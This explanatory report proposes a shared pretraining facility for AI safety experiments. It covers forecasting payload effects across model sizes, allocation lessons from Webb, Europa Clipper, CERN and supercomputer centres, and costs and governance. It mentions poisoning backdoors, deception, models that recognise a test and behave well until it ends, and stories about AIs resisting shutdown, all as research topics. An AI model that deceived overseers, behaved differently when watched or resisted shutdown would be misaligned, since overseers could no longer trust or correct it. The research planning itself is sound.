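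Small models also score near chance on many tests, which can hide their progress. Marin found that accuracy stayed near chance below about 10²¹ FLOP, even while the models were giving the right answers higher probabilities. On a question with four options, a model might raise the probability of the right answer from 20% to 30% but still choose a wrong answer that it gives 35%, so an experimenter who counted only correct answers would see no change.

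Marin therefore forecasts accuracy in two steps. It uses training compute to predict how much probability a model will give to correct answers, then converts this into accuracy with a curve fitted to other developers' models. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), at Apple, argue that errors in the two steps compound. Using models with up to 17 billion parameters, they found that the logarithm of accuracy follows a simple power law in the training budget, as long as the ratio of tokens to parameters stays fixed. Forecasts made directly from the training budget extrapolated better than the two-step ones.

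These forecasts mostly concern base models. Progress in post-training is less steady. Most intermediate versions of Snowball got worse on at least some benchmarks, although each generation was better overall. Marin has also tried to compare post-trained models after adjusting for the compute they used, but Feuer calls the science behind this immature.

### Few safety experiments at more than one size

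No project seems to have tested how well small runs predict safety behaviour in larger models, as DataDecide did for benchmark performance. The clearest result across model sizes comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor hardly changes as models grow. The Hubble models came in two sizes but were used to test memorisation, while *Alignment Pretraining* and *Deep Ignorance* each used only one size.

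Midtraining experiments cost less, so researchers have repeated them at more model sizes, but the results do not isolate the effect of size. Geodesic's settings worked best on the middle-sized of its three models, but the weaker results on the other two may reflect badly chosen settings. Baines and colleagues saw a larger benefit in GLM-4.5-Air than in a smaller Gemma model, but the two models come from different companies and differ in much besides size. OpenAI used a larger model than Tice and colleagues did and found weaker effects, but it also used fewer documents, added them later and followed them with reinforcement learning.

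Researchers also have to decide what to hold constant as models grow. Poisoning seems to depend on the number of documents, but Wei and colleagues found that a fixed number of copies leaves a weaker trace when a model trains on more other text. A model trained on 2.4 trillion tokens would need 24 billion tokens of documents, instead of 5.5 billion, to keep the 1% share that Tice and colleagues used. If researchers stayed at 5.5 billion and the effect shrank, they could not tell whether model size or dilution was responsible.

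Reinforcement learning also complicates the comparison. It removed most of the benefit of midtraining in Baines and colleagues' experiment but not in Kutasov and colleagues'. Small models cannot do many of the tasks used in reinforcement learning. An effect could hold in base models from one billion to a hundred billion parameters, then disappear when the larger model is trained to act as an agent.

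A null result in a small model means little, because a model that can't plan a deception will show none whether or not its training data contained the payload. Measuring the probabilities of a model's answers instead of its choices would help with simple questions, as it does for benchmarks, but it would help less with long tasks that involve many decisions.

### What a series of shared runs should contain

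Checking whether a trend bends takes at least three model sizes, because a straight line fits any two points exactly. The sizes should also be far apart. The table gives one possible series, with costs based on the October rental price and the speed of Tice and colleagues' runs.

| Parameters | Tokens | FLOP | Cost of a treated model and a control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²¹ | $6,000 |
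| 6.9 billion | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | $110,000 |
| 30 billion | 2.4 trillion | 4.3 × 10²³ | $2.1 million |

Each model takes about 19 times as much compute to train as the one before. The smallest is trained on 200 billion tokens so that its training compute passes 10²¹ FLOP, where Marin's models began to do better than chance. Training a few extra models of that size on different amounts of text would provide the variety that Kricheli and colleagues recommend and cost only about $3,000 per model.

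Suppose a payload's effect, in percentage points, changes along a straight line as the logarithm of computing grows. With n pairs of models at log-computing x₁ to xₙ, the forecast for a larger model at x* has variance

2σ² × [1/n + (x* − x̄)² / Σ(xᵢ − x̄)²]

Here x̄ is the average of the x values, and σ is again the variation between runs that differ only in their seeds. Abecassis and colleagues projected that a leading run in 2026 would cost $1.1 billion, and such a run would use roughly a thousand times as much computing as the 30-billion-parameter model. If σ is three points, a forecast for that run from the two larger pairs alone has a standard error of about 17 points. Adding the $6,000 pair reduces the standard error to 10. Training three pairs instead of one at each of the two smaller sizes would cost another $230,000 and reduce it to 8.5.

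Even the best of these forecasts could easily miss by 15 points, and the true trend may not be straight. A facility could tell users whether an effect was growing or shrinking across its own models, but it should be very cautious about estimating the size of that effect in a frontier model.

Part of such a series already exists. The Delphi release includes models at 10²¹, 10²² and 10²³ FLOP with several random seeds, and the means to reproduce the training data exactly. A safety group could train altered versions and use Marin's models as controls. Training one altered model at each size would cost about $2,400, $24,000 and $240,000 at the same rates. The seeds would also give a direct estimate of σ for any test that can be run on a base model. The data are mostly English, though, and the models were trained on far fewer tokens per parameter than most models in use.

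The largest pair in the table costs nineteen times as much as the middle one, so a committee should fund it only if the effect at 6.9 billion parameters is larger than chance and survives post-training, and if a result at the next size could change somebody's decision. For example, if a payload lowered deception by 20 points at one billion parameters and by 12 at 6.9 billion, a straight line would give 4 points at 30 billion, but the effect might instead level off at 12. Those two outcomes are about two standard errors apart for a single pair, so one pair would probably be enough to distinguish them, and a developer would care which was right.

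If the effect is 12 points at both sizes, the third run is harder to justify. With Geodesic's method, a team could run a cheaper check on a released 120-billion-parameter model for about $1,900, provided the payload still works when added late. Teams should run that check first for any payload of added documents. They may also be able to end some branches early. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling* tests forecasts of a midtraining run's final mathematics loss based on the first part of the run, but no comparable method seems to exist for deception.

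A payload that has no effect at one billion parameters should be included in the middle run only if its designers can explain which ability the small model lacked that hid the effect. Filtering experiments may often qualify, because a very small model learns too little about a difficult subject for filtering to make a measurable difference.

### A test that could change minds

People who think only frontier models matter can reply that a ladder of model sizes would miss the effects they worry about. A straight line fitted to three weak models can't predict an ability that appears only in stronger ones, such as recognising a test and behaving well until it is over.

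Research on training methods gives some reason to doubt that results from small runs carry over to large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little, or even do harm, in small runs but become more useful as compute grows. In its invented example, a mixture of experts reduces the compute needed by a tenth at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. If safety interventions behave like this, a committee that promoted only those with visible effects in small models would discard some of the best ones.

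Souly and colleagues used a series of small models to get a result that went against what many people expected of large ones. People disagree about how often small models produce such results, and researchers could measure that.

They could take ten payloads of added documents, test them in branches of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, and publish a forecast of whether each would raise or lower deception in a much larger one. Marin could then branch its 535-billion-parameter model, which took about a hundred times as much computing, once for each payload and once for a control. At the $33,000 a branch estimated earlier, the eleven branches would cost about $360,000. If small models were no guide at all, the chance of getting at least nine of the ten forecasts right would be 11 in 1,024, or about 1%. Nine or ten correct forecasts would therefore be hard to dismiss as luck, while five or six would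 be a good reason not to build the facility, at least for experiments of this kind.

The payloads' effects would need to be large enough for their direction to be clear, and the test would not cover filtering. A sceptic could also object that Marin's model is well behind the frontier, but a company could answer this by running the same test on a late checkpoint of its own model. If each branch cost 0.1% of a $1.1 billion run, eleven would cost about $12 million. Testing only two or three payloads would be cheaper but would provide almost no evidence, since random guessing would get all three directions right one time in eight.

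The company should measure every branch before and after reinforcement learning. If the forecasts were accurate before reinforcement learning but not after, model size would not be the main obstacle, and a shared facility would do better to spend its money on realistic post-training of its 6.9-billion-parameter models than on a pair of 30-billion-parameter models.

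## How telescopes, space probes and accelerators choose among experiments

A facility that could afford only one or two large pretraining runs would have to turn most proposals away. Other sciences have faced this problem for decades with instruments that are too expensive to duplicate. Astronomers divide a telescope's time, space agencies divide the mass and power of a spacecraft, and particle physicists decide which detectors to build around an accelerator.

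### From a call for proposals to an observation

Astronomers from any country can ask for time on the Hubble and James Webb space telescopes. The Space Telescope Science Institute (STScI) in Baltimore holds a competition for each about once a year. *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection* (Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz, 2026) describes the most recent complete round for Webb. STScI published the call on August 1, 2025, with a deadline in mid-October, and received 2,930 proposals, a record for any major observatory. Reviewers met in February 2026, STScI announced the results on March 13, and the observing year began on July 1, eleven months after the call.

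How a proposal was reviewed depended mainly on how many hours it requested. Outside reviewers graded requests for up to 20 hours individually, without meeting. Requests for between 20 and 130 hours went to 18 panels, which graded them all in advance and then met online for four days to discuss only about the top third. Two executive committees met in person to consider the largest requests. More than 500 scientists took part. They reported 183 proposals for possible breaches of the rules, and STScI removed 75 of these for faults such as exceeding the page limit or revealing who had written them.

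According to STScI's *HST Proposal Selection Procedures*, reviewers grade each Hubble proposal on three equally weighted criteria: its importance within a narrow specialty, its importance to other fields, and whether the work is feasible and needs Hubble. Each panel ranks its proposals, and STScI goes down the list until the panel's share of telescope time runs out. STScI's director makes the final decision.

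The size of each panel's pool depends on how much time its applicants requested, so nobody has to decide whether planets deserve more time than galaxies. But a field can gain time by submitting more proposals. An individual team has less reason to inflate its request. STScI tells Hubble's reviewers to accept or reject each proposal without trimming it, so a team that asks for twice what it needs may get nothing.

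Panels also have to consider overlap between proposals. Webb's panels rank enough proposals to fill twice their allocation, which leaves substitutes if two of the best would produce nearly the same science. A team has to justify repeating an existing observation with the same target and instrument settings and a similar exposure time. After selection, STScI's staff check that each observation is technically possible.

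In that round, astronomers requested 99,782 hours and received 8,009, or about 12.5 hours requested for each one granted. STScI accepted 8.9% of the proposals. Demand rose again in the next round, with 3,639 proposals and 18 hours requested for each one available, according to STScI's news page *Cheops Guest Observers Opportunity*. Hubble was less oversubscribed in spring 2026, with about 7.5 orbits requested for each one available (Hamanowicz, 2026, *HST Cycle 34*).

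Reviewers' time has become scarce too. STScI has moved most Webb requests for 20 to 50 hours to the outside reviewers, so no panel will discuss them. STScI's *JWST New Features and Updates* also warns that leaders of current proposals may have to review other people's proposals in the following round. ALMA, an array of radio telescopes in Chile, already has applicants review one another's proposals. *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026) finds no significant difference between this system and the earlier panels in how they ranked proposals led by women and men.

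AI writing tools may add to the load. STScI allows them if applicants disclose their use, but it disqualifies proposals that cite invented references. Moro-Martín and Hamanowicz say that the people who submitted the most proposals in the 2025 round had none accepted.

### What anonymous review changed

Hubble's selection process changed after *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection* (Reid, 2014) found that proposals led by men had a higher success rate than those led by women in each of eleven rounds. The difference in a single round could have been chance, but the consistent pattern suggested a systematic effect. Overall, 23.5% of proposals led by men and 18.6% of those led by women succeeded, according to *Dual-anonymous peer review gains traction* (Berkowitz, 2021).

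STScI tried removing the leader's name from the list of team members, which made no difference. In 2018 it began requiring applicants to anonymize the whole proposal, so they could no longer identify earlier papers as their own. An observer sat in on each discussion and intervened if the reviewers began talking about the team instead of the science. Reviewers saw a statement of the team's expertise only after ranking the proposals, and could then mark down a team that seemed unable to do the work.

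Over the next three rounds, the gap between men and women fell from about five percentage points to one. First-time leaders led 30% of the successful proposals, up from around 5% in the previous decade. *Dual-anonymization yields promising results for reducing gender bias* (Johnson and Kirk, 2020) found that male reviewers had rated women's proposals lower than men's before the change but not afterwards, so anonymity probably helped narrow the gap. Some of the rise in first-time leaders may come from a change in who applied, because junior astronomers had told STScI that they would be more willing to lead a proposal under the new system.

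A proposal leader's experience may also affect the proposal's chances. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024) examines 10,579 proposals for XMM-Newton, a European X-ray telescope. Proposals led by men succeeded 41.5% of the time, and those led by women 37.7%. Success rates rose with years since the leader's doctorate, and the women were on average earlier in their careers, but this difference in experience explained only a small part of the gap.

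Webb has used anonymous review from the start. *An update to 'Allocating time on scientific platforms in outer space'* (Williams, 2026) covers 1,208 Webb programmes over five rounds and finds no overall relation between a leader's gender and the hours awarded. Leaders who had already won time on Webb received about 19% more hours than newcomers with otherwise similar programmes, and leaders based in the United States received about 14% more than those elsewhere. Williams looked only at successful proposals, so these figures describe the size of an award and not the chance of winning one. Experienced teams may also simply ask for more hours.

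### Time outside the open competition

NASA promised observing time to the scientists who built Webb's instruments, in return for the many years they worked before the telescope produced any data. STScI's *Policy 9* (2010) gives 900 hours each to the teams behind the main near-infrared camera and the near-infrared spectrograph, and smaller amounts to others, for a total of 4,020 hours over the first thirty months. To keep time available for other astronomers, the policy limits this guaranteed time to 49% of observing in the first year, 33% in the second and 10% in the third.

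Governments that contribute to a telescope also want observing time for their scientists. STScI's *JWST Key Policies* promises scientists in European Space Agency (ESA) member states at least 15% of Webb's time, averaged over its life, and scientists in Canada at least 5%. So far the normal competition has met both minimums without a quota. In the 2025 round, the shares were 26.5% for ESA member states and 5.6% for Canada.

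STScI's director controls another reserve of time, up to 10% of each year according to planning slides hosted by the Royal Observatory Edinburgh (2016). Astronomers can apply for some of it whenever something unexpected appears, such as a supernova or a comet from outside the solar system. The director can also use it for projects that a committee would probably reject. Reid (2026) writes in *30 Years of Strategic Director's Discretionary Time (DDT) Programs* that committees "tend to average out to a risk-averse posture" and avoid very large or uncertain programmes.

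The best-known example is the Hubble Deep Field. In December 1995 Robert Williams, then the director, had Hubble photograph an apparently empty patch of sky for ten days. Some eminent astronomers had misgivings, but the image was full of distant galaxies and changed how astronomers understood galaxy formation. An article celebrating thirty years of such projects is not a representative sample of the risks directors have taken, but it does describe how a director who overrules the usual caution is personally responsible if the project disappoints.

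Teams that win time on Webb usually get exclusive use of the data for a period. For requests of up to 130 hours, this period is twelve months by default, and teams can shorten or waive it. Teams with larger programmes get no exclusive period unless they ask for one and the committee agrees. In the 2025 round, 28% of the hours were for data that STScI would release immediately.

Popular Science's *A fierce competition will decide James Webb Space Telescope's next views* reports a disagreement over whether to abolish exclusive periods. Immediate release lets more people use an expensive telescope's data. But a student who spent months designing an observation could lose the result to a larger group that analysed the same data faster, so small teams would have less reason to propose observations.

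In Webb's first year, the director divided 530 hours of observing time among thirteen teams and waived the usual period of exclusive access to their data, according to STScI's *JWST Director's Discretionary Time*. The data became public immediately so that other astronomers could see how the instruments performed before writing proposals for the second year.

### Instruments that travel together

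Telescope users mostly take turns, but the instruments on a space probe fly together for years and must share limited mass, power, data storage and money. NASA usually begins with an announcement of opportunity, which sets out the mission's scientific goals and the resources available. Each team proposes a complete instrument, with a lead scientist, an engineering plan and a budget. Reviewers judge the science separately from the technical and cost risks, and the head of NASA's science directorate chooses among the proposals. ESA runs a similar competition and pays for the spacecraft, but national governments normally pay for the instruments, so a European team also needs a funding commitment from its government.

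One example is Europa Clipper, which NASA launched in October 2024 towards Europa, a moon of Jupiter with an ocean beneath its ice. NASA received 33 instrument proposals and selected nine in 2015. Pappalardo (2017), in *Europa Clipper*, lists what each would contribute, including a radar to look through the ice, a mass spectrometer to sample the thin atmosphere, and a magnetometer to detect the ocean by its effect on Jupiter's magnetic field. Electrically charged gas around Europa also distorts that field, so the payload includes an instrument to measure the gas. If reviewers had ranked each proposal only on its own merits, they could have chosen the magnetometer without the instrument needed to interpret its readings.

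Instrument designs tend to grow after selection, so a mission needs a way to decide which teams get extra mass. *Bidding Your Way to the Launch Pad* (Wessen and Porter, 2013) compares three methods. If a manager decides, teams request more than they need because they expect a cut, and they lose nothing by appealing. If the teams decide in a committee, they may argue until the deadline, when the most forceful members impose a solution.

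The third method is a market. In the 1990s the twelve instrument teams on Cassini, a probe to Saturn, could trade their allotments of mass, money and power. One team might give mass to a second, which gave money to a third, which gave power to the first. Every team in a trade had to agree to it, so there was no decision to appeal. The cost of the instruments grew by less than 1%, and their total mass fell by 7% from what the teams had proposed. Wessen and Porter are not neutral judges, because they have spent years developing such markets. They acknowledge that several other NASA projects considered a market and rejected it.

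Instruments can also interfere with one another physically. A magnetometer picks up fields from the spacecraft's own wiring and motors, so Europa Clipper carries its magnetometer sensors on a boom about 8.5 metres long. Before a launch, engineers run the instruments separately and then together in a shielded chamber, and look for readings that change when another instrument comes on. Bordt and Pawelczyk use short training runs to make the same kind of comparison. Engineers who find interference have more remedies, however, such as shielding a cable or scheduling two instruments to work at different times.

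### The magnetometer that cost too much

Europa Clipper's original magnetometer, ICEMAG, never flew. In 2017 NASA gave every instrument on the mission a cost limit, called a trigger, to keep the mission from taking money that other planetary research needed. If an instrument's estimated cost exceeded its trigger, the problem went from the lead scientist to the project's managers and eventually to NASA headquarters.

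ICEMAG's cost trigger was $29.6 million in February 2017. NASA raised it repeatedly, partly because the instrument was hard to fit to the spacecraft, and it reached $37.3 million by January 2019. The next month, the team estimated a total cost of $45.6 million, about three times what it had proposed. Thomas Zurbuchen, then head of NASA's science directorate, ended the project while it was still in preliminary design. He explained the decision in a memo that SpaceRef published as *ICEMAG Update on Europa Clipper* (2019).

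Zurbuchen accepted that the mission needed a magnetometer, so NASA replaced ICEMAG with a simpler one and invited ICEMAG's co-investigators to stay on the science team. Margaret Kivelson, who had led the magnetometer team on an earlier mission to Jupiter, took charge of the science for the replacement, according to Scientific American.

The spacecraft also contributed to the rising costs. When NASA's advisers later asked whether the agency was singling out the instruments, the project manager replied that the instruments and the spacecraft had each used about $70 million of the mission's reserves, SpaceNews reported. However, an instrument is easier to remove than part of the spacecraft.

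### How CERN builds and runs an experiment

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, was established by a treaty that came into force in 1954. Its member states, 25 of them by 2025, pay roughly in proportion to national income, and Germany pays about a fifth of the total. Each state has one vote on the governing council, whatever it pays. The member states' contributions mainly cover the accelerators and the laboratory's staff. The universities and funding agencies of the physicists who use a detector pay most of its cost, and non-member countries, including the United States, can take part on the same basis.

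A group that wants to build an experiment at CERN's Large Hadron Collider first submits a letter of intent. A committee of outside physicists reviews it and, if the idea is promising, asks for a full technical proposal. CERN's Research Board, which the director-general chairs, then decides whether to approve the experiment.

In 1992 the committee received three letters of intent for large general-purpose detectors. It chose CMS and ATLAS, which two earlier groups had merged to form, and turned down the third. CERN approved both in 1996 and limited the cost of materials to 475 million Swiss francs each. Funding two detectors with overlapping aims gave physicists an independent check. When ATLAS and CMS announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012, each had found it with different equipment.

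The institutes in a collaboration sign a memorandum of understanding, which lists the parts each will deliver and the costs each will share. The memorandum is not legally binding, but representatives of the funding agencies meet regularly to review spending and progress, so an institute that falls behind has to explain why to the agencies that fund the other institutes.

The collider's main detectors all take data at the same time, so their teams have to ration data rather than beam time. Bunches of protons can cross inside ATLAS about 40 million times a second, but the collaboration can keep full records of at most a few thousand of those crossings. Its members negotiate a list of rules, called a trigger menu, for what to keep. A group looking for an unusual particle has to persuade its colleagues to reserve some recording capacity for the search, because nobody can recover a discarded collision.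 CERN allocates time on its smaller beams more like telescope time, with committees awarding experiments a few shifts or weeks.

Authorship is shared as well. Papers from the ATLAS and CMS collaborations normally list all qualified members in alphabetical order, and a new member of ATLAS typically qualifies through about a year of technical work. In 2015 a joint paper on the mass of the Higgs boson listed 5,154 authors, which took up 24 of its 33 pages. The sociologist Karin Knorr Cetina spent years observing physicists at CERN and argued in *Epistemic Cultures* (1999) that the collaboration had largely replaced the individual scientist as the producer of knowledge. This practice gives credit to someone who spent five years on a cooling system, but an employer cannot tell from the author list what each person did.

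The collaborations also keep their data private for much longer than Webb's users do. Under a policy CERN announced in 2020, they begin releasing data suitable for research about five years after collecting them. The data are hard to use without detailed knowledge of the detector, and early access is part of what an institute gets for helping to build it.

### The Super Collider and other expensive delays

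The United States once planned a much larger machine, the Superconducting Super Collider in Texas, with a ring of about 87 kilometres and nearly three times the collision energy planned for CERN's collider. Its estimated cost rose from about $4.4 billion in 1987 to more than $11 billion in 1993. Congress cancelled it that October, after the government had spent about $2 billion and contractors had dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnel. Two large collaborations had been designing detectors for it and had no other accelerator to use them on.

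Historians Michael Riordan, Lillian Hoddeson and Adrienne Kolb, in *Tunnel Visions* (2015), find several causes for the Super Collider's cancellation. Costs kept rising, physicists clashed with managers from the defence industry, and most of the expected foreign money never arrived. The end of the Cold War also weakened the political case for a huge national project. Congress had to vote on the project's funding every year, which gave opponents repeated chances to stop it. CERN's members can argue over its budget too, but a treaty makes it harder for one government to withdraw suddenly.

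Projects backed by a treaty can still be delayed. In 2001 CERN found that the Large Hadron Collider would cost far more than planned, and it moved the expected completion date from 2005 to 2007. Protons first circulated in September 2008. Nine days later a faulty electrical connection damaged dozens of magnets, and the repairs took more than a year. The Webb telescope reached space in December 2021, over a decade later than NASA had first hoped, at a cost of about $10 billion. These delays were long enough that a doctoral student who had planned a thesis around either machine would have had to change topic.

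### Time on public supercomputers

Of existing competitions, those run by publicly funded computing centres most resemble a competition for training runs. The US Department of Energy's INCITE programme awards up to 60% of the time on the department's most powerful computers, at the Argonne and Oak Ridge national laboratories, for open research. Researchers from any country can apply once a year. Outside scientists judge the importance of the work, while the centres' staff check whether the software can make use of such a large machine. Projects can last up to three years but must renew each year, and the centres can take back hours from a team that uses them too slowly. Other competitions and the centres' directors allocate the remaining time, so a team doesn't need an INCITE award to get a small amount for preparation.

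EuroHPC is a partnership through which the European Union and participating countries buy supercomputers. The Union's share of a machine's time depends on how much of the cost it paid, and the host country or consortium allocates the rest. Applications for the largest awards go through scientific peer review. Teams that only need to test or adapt their software can get smaller amounts of time through a quicker technical check. EuroHPC has also added separate routes for companies developing AI, which often cannot wait months for a committee's decision.

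The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation launched in January 2024, combines government machines with computing and services donated by companies. Researchers apply for whichever resource suits their project. The arrangement depends on what the donors choose to offer, but it lets the government start the programme without first building a data centre.

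All three programmes give each team supercomputer hours and let it run its own work. Two teams on the same supercomputer normally use separate processors, so one may slow the other down but will not change its results. Reviewers therefore do not have to ask whether a climate simulation is compatible with a study of proteins. The programmes also do not ask several teams to agree on one calculation. A team that wins enough time to train a language model decides for itself what goes into the training data.

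### What depends on using the instrument again

An observation does not change the Webb telescope, so STScI can rank most proposals separately and accept them in order until the available hours are filled. A payload in a training run changes the model that all the other payloads share, so the value of including one can depend on which others the committee has accepted. Choosing instruments for Europa Clipper is a better comparison, since NASA had to choose a set that would work together.

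Astronomers whose proposals are rejected can soon apply again. STScI opened the latest call for Webb four months after announcing the previous results. A payload rejected from a shared pretraining run would have to wait for another run, which might use a different architecture or corpus. The arrangements for Webb's first years also depended on there being later years. NASA could give the instrument builders up to 49% of the observing time in the first year because other astronomers would get more in the second and third. The early public data were useful because astronomers could apply what they learned to their next proposals.

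The director's reserve works because a telescope can turn to a new target whenever something happens. But if a researcher has an idea halfway through a pretraining run, the facility can add documents only to the second half. Branching from a checkpoint restores some of this freedom, but not for experiments that have to begin with the first token.

Interference between experiments is easier to fix on a space probe than in a training run. Even after launch, controllers can switch off an instrument that disturbs the others, and the next readings will be clean. If a payload spoils a model, leaving its documents out of the remaining training does not undo their effect. The team has to go back to a checkpoint from before the payload appeared and pay to train everyone else's experiments again from there.

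## Who would choose, pay and answer for a shared run

A facility with Webb's calendar would take much longer to choose its payloads than to train with them. In Webb's latest complete round, astronomers waited eleven months between the call for proposals and the start of the observing year. Marin's largest run finished pretraining 113 days, or less than four months, after the chips became available. According to Dial, the plan was about 25 days to get everything working on the hardware, 80 days of training and 15 days in reserve.

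Its models would also be out of date. Using Marin's own tests, Feuer estimates that Snowball is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. That lag could roughly double if a facility fixed its recipe when it opened a call and then took eleven months to select payloads. An old recipe does little harm to a study of how many copies of a text a model must train on to memorise it, but much more to a study of long agentic tasks, which needs a capable model.

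### Shorter calls and smaller runs

Some university clusters already work faster. Projects on Marlowe, Stanford University's cluster for its own faculty, last one cycle of about twelve weeks (Stanford's *Apply for access to Marlowe*). Stanford also holds dedicated cycles for "hero runs". In the first, researchers trained a model called PSI-32B on 192 H100s (Stanford's *First Hero Run Concludes; Next Cycle Opens July 2*).

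Large runs inconvenience a cluster's other users. Stanford's *Scaling Run Completed* describes a weekend in July 2026 when one team used up to 192 H100s for about 64 hours to tune its training settings. Stanford announced the run two days ahead, interrupted other users' batch jobs on Friday afternoon and let them resume on Monday morning. Training one of Tice and colleagues' models would occupy the same chips for a little over four days. A university could probably host a run of that size without buying anything, if it did so only a few times a year.

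A shared facility could therefore hold two calls a year for a model with 6.9 billion parameters. Teams might get three weeks to write a two-page proposal. Ranking the proposals and testing the best ones for interference might take another three weeks, and assembling the data and training the model two more. The whole process would then take eight weeks, which is feasible for forty proposals but not for the thousands that Webb receives. The facility would occasionally also train a pair of 30-billion-parameter models, which would take about a month on 1,024 H100s.

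The facility can accommodate late ideas more easily than the comparison with telescopes suggests. If it keeps the checkpoint from the end of the trunk, it can add a branch months later for about $5,000. It could also leave two or three branches unassigned in every round and let its director award them within a week or so. Neither option helps researchers whose documents must be in the training data from the start of the run.

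Having approved payloads waiting would also be useful. The cloud company CoreWeave delivered Marin's chips several weeks early, and a facility that had to call for proposals before using them would waste much of that extra time.

### What a payload may use, and who may refuse it

A token limit might let all the payloads in the trunk share 1% of its data, which is 5 billion tokens in a trunk of 500 billion, with no team taking more than a fifth of that. This limit alone would not reliably limit the damage a payload can do, because a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor.

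Each agreement should therefore also limit how much a payload may disturb the other experiments and the model. In the short test runs, a payload should not change another team's outcome by more than it varies by chance, and all the payloads together should not make the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text. Any payload meant to change the model's general behaviour should go into a branch, even if it passes the short tests.

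The engineer in charge should be able to refuse a payload that fails these tests or arrives late. A safety reviewer who reads every payload should be able to refuse documents that would teach the model something dangerous. Other teams should be able to ask that a payload be kept separate from theirs, but not that it be excluded, since a rival could otherwise block an experiment by alleging interference. Sponsors should have no veto, but a company that donates chips can still decline to donate again, so the facility should publish its refusals with the reasons so that outsiders can at least see any pattern.

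The committee also needs a way to turn down good experiments that belong elsewhere. Stanford asks applicants to its Marlowe cluster to explain why an ordinary laboratory, a commercial cloud or the university's other cluster would not meet their needs. A shared facility should similarly ask applicants why they can't use an already released model.

### Six proposals for one run

Suppose the facility invites proposals for experiments on a 6.9-billion-parameter model, with a trunk of 500 billion tokens and branches of 50 billion, and receives six.

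| Proposed experiment | Change to the data | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Memorisation of invented biographies | 80 million tokens added | Trunk |
| A backdoor that makes the model print gibberish | 500,000 tokens added | Trunk |
| Recognition of an invented safety test from descriptions of it | 20 million tokens added | Branch |
| Stories about AIs that admit their mistakes | 500 million tokens added | Branch |
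| Stories about AIs that resist being shut down | 500 million tokens added | Branch |
| Removal of discussion of AI | About 9% of the corpus removed | A full run of its own |

The biographies and the backdoor can share the trunk because they are small and unrelated, as long as the trigger never appears in a biography. The two sets of stories need separate branches because both could change how often the model deceives people. Another branch, with nothing added, would be their control.

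The descriptions of the safety test are small enough to include in the trunk, but they would spoil the filtering experiment there. The filtered and ordinary models should train on the same biographies and poisoned documents, so that the filter is the only difference between them. The descriptions discuss AI, which the filter is meant to remove. Including them in the filtered model's data would partly undo the filter, and leaving them out would create a second difference between the models. Moving them to a branch avoids this problem.

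At the rates used for the earlier cost estimates, the trunk would cost about $50,000, the four branches $20,000 and the filtered run $55,000, or $125,000 in total. The filtered run has the best claim to the facility, because nobody can remove data from the training of an existing model, but a committee short of money could save $55,000 by rejecting it. The story teams could use Geodesic's much cheaper method instead.

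Either story team could object that late documents sometimes have the opposite effect from early ones, as Tice and colleagues found. The objection is fair, but it means that the team also needs a full run and should compete with the filtering team on those terms. A committee that accepts whatever fits most easily into one model will tend to fill a shared run with experiments that did not need one.

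### Chips are easier to find than salaries

Governments, companies and foundations already give away enough computing for runs of this size. Dempsey (2026), in *Pushing the boundaries of AI development*, reports that companies have contributed about $100 million in kind to the pilot of the US National AI Research Resource. The pilot also involves 14 federal agencies and has supported more than 600 projects. The US Department of Energy's computing centre NERSC offers each project up to 25,000 node-hours, with four A100 chips per node, under its *Call for Proposals for High-Impact Science at Scale on Perlmutter*.

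The table shows roughly how many of Tice and colleagues' models the computing from each of several awards could train. The NERSC figure assumes that an A100 does a little under half the work of an H100.

| Source | Award | Equivalent in 6.9-billion-parameter models | Condition or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Foundation | Chips for Marin's 535-billion-parameter run | 110 | The run had a December deadline |
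| Google | Chips for Marin's 32-billion-parameter run | 54 | Google could reclaim many of the chips at short notice |
| EuroHPC | Time on Leonardo for OpenEuroLLM's 9-billion-parameter model | 24 | The largest awards need scientific peer review |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $500,000 of computing for Geodesic | 9 | For one quarter |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | About $170,000 per project, if companies' gifts were spread evenly | 3 | Depends on what donors offer |
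| NERSC | Up to 100,000 A100-hours per project | 2 | For work that uses at least 1,024 GPUs at once |

Open Athena has not published the value of the Huang Foundation's gift, which Hall describes as support for Marin's computing over the coming year. Renting 768 H100s for the planned 120 days would cost about $6 million, and Marin's GB200s are faster and more expensive. Google's early help was smaller: 512 of its TPU v5e cores for the 8-billion-parameter model.

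Not every programme would suit a safety experiment. Another NERSC call, for AI in science, asks for teams with a deep understanding of a scientific domain and results that already demonstrate the idea. A proposal to train a more deceptive model would not fit that call well. Nvidia makes academic grants every quarter, but the hours expire after six months, according to the terms that CTTC reposts, so ten professors who each won a grant in a different quarter could not save their hours for a common run.

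The largest relevant award is the $152 million from the National Science Foundation and Nvidia to Ai2. Ai2 could invite payloads without looking for new hardware. In Britain, Isambard already provides Geodesic's computing. Thinking Machines' fine-tuning grants would help researchers study a shared run's models afterwards.

Most of these awards are for machine time and can't be used to pay engineers. If an engineer costs $250,000 a year with overheads, a staff of four costs $1 million, as much as training nine matched pairs at 6.9 billion parameters. A facility that trained only one such pair a year would spend nine times as much on staff as on computing. Staffing is a more serious financial objection than the price of chips.

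The best reply is to use an existing organisation rather than found a new one. Marin, Ai2 and the national computing centres already employ people who can keep a large run going. A philanthropic funder could pay one of these organisations to add two posts, one to assemble and check the payloads and one to manage the calls and measurements. Coefficient Giving already supports Geodesic's work on training data, so it would be a natural funder to ask. The two posts and two rounds like the one in the example would cost about $750,000 a year, slightly less than the amount requested for the single project on Manifund.

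In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026), Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, calls for a research commons with the resources to compete, so that a few companies do not decide who can work at the frontier. Such a commons would have to be much larger than a facility costing $750,000 a year, but the smaller facility could show a government whether academics can agree on a common run before anyone asks for a billion dollars.

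### Credit for the people who keep a run alive

Large model releases often list hundreds of authors. Hall dislikes this because readers can't tell who did what, and he names people and describes their work in his own launch note. For example, he credits Isaac Hodes with narrowing a large set of experiments to the few questions the team had to answer before launch, which is essential work that would seldom earn anyone a paper.

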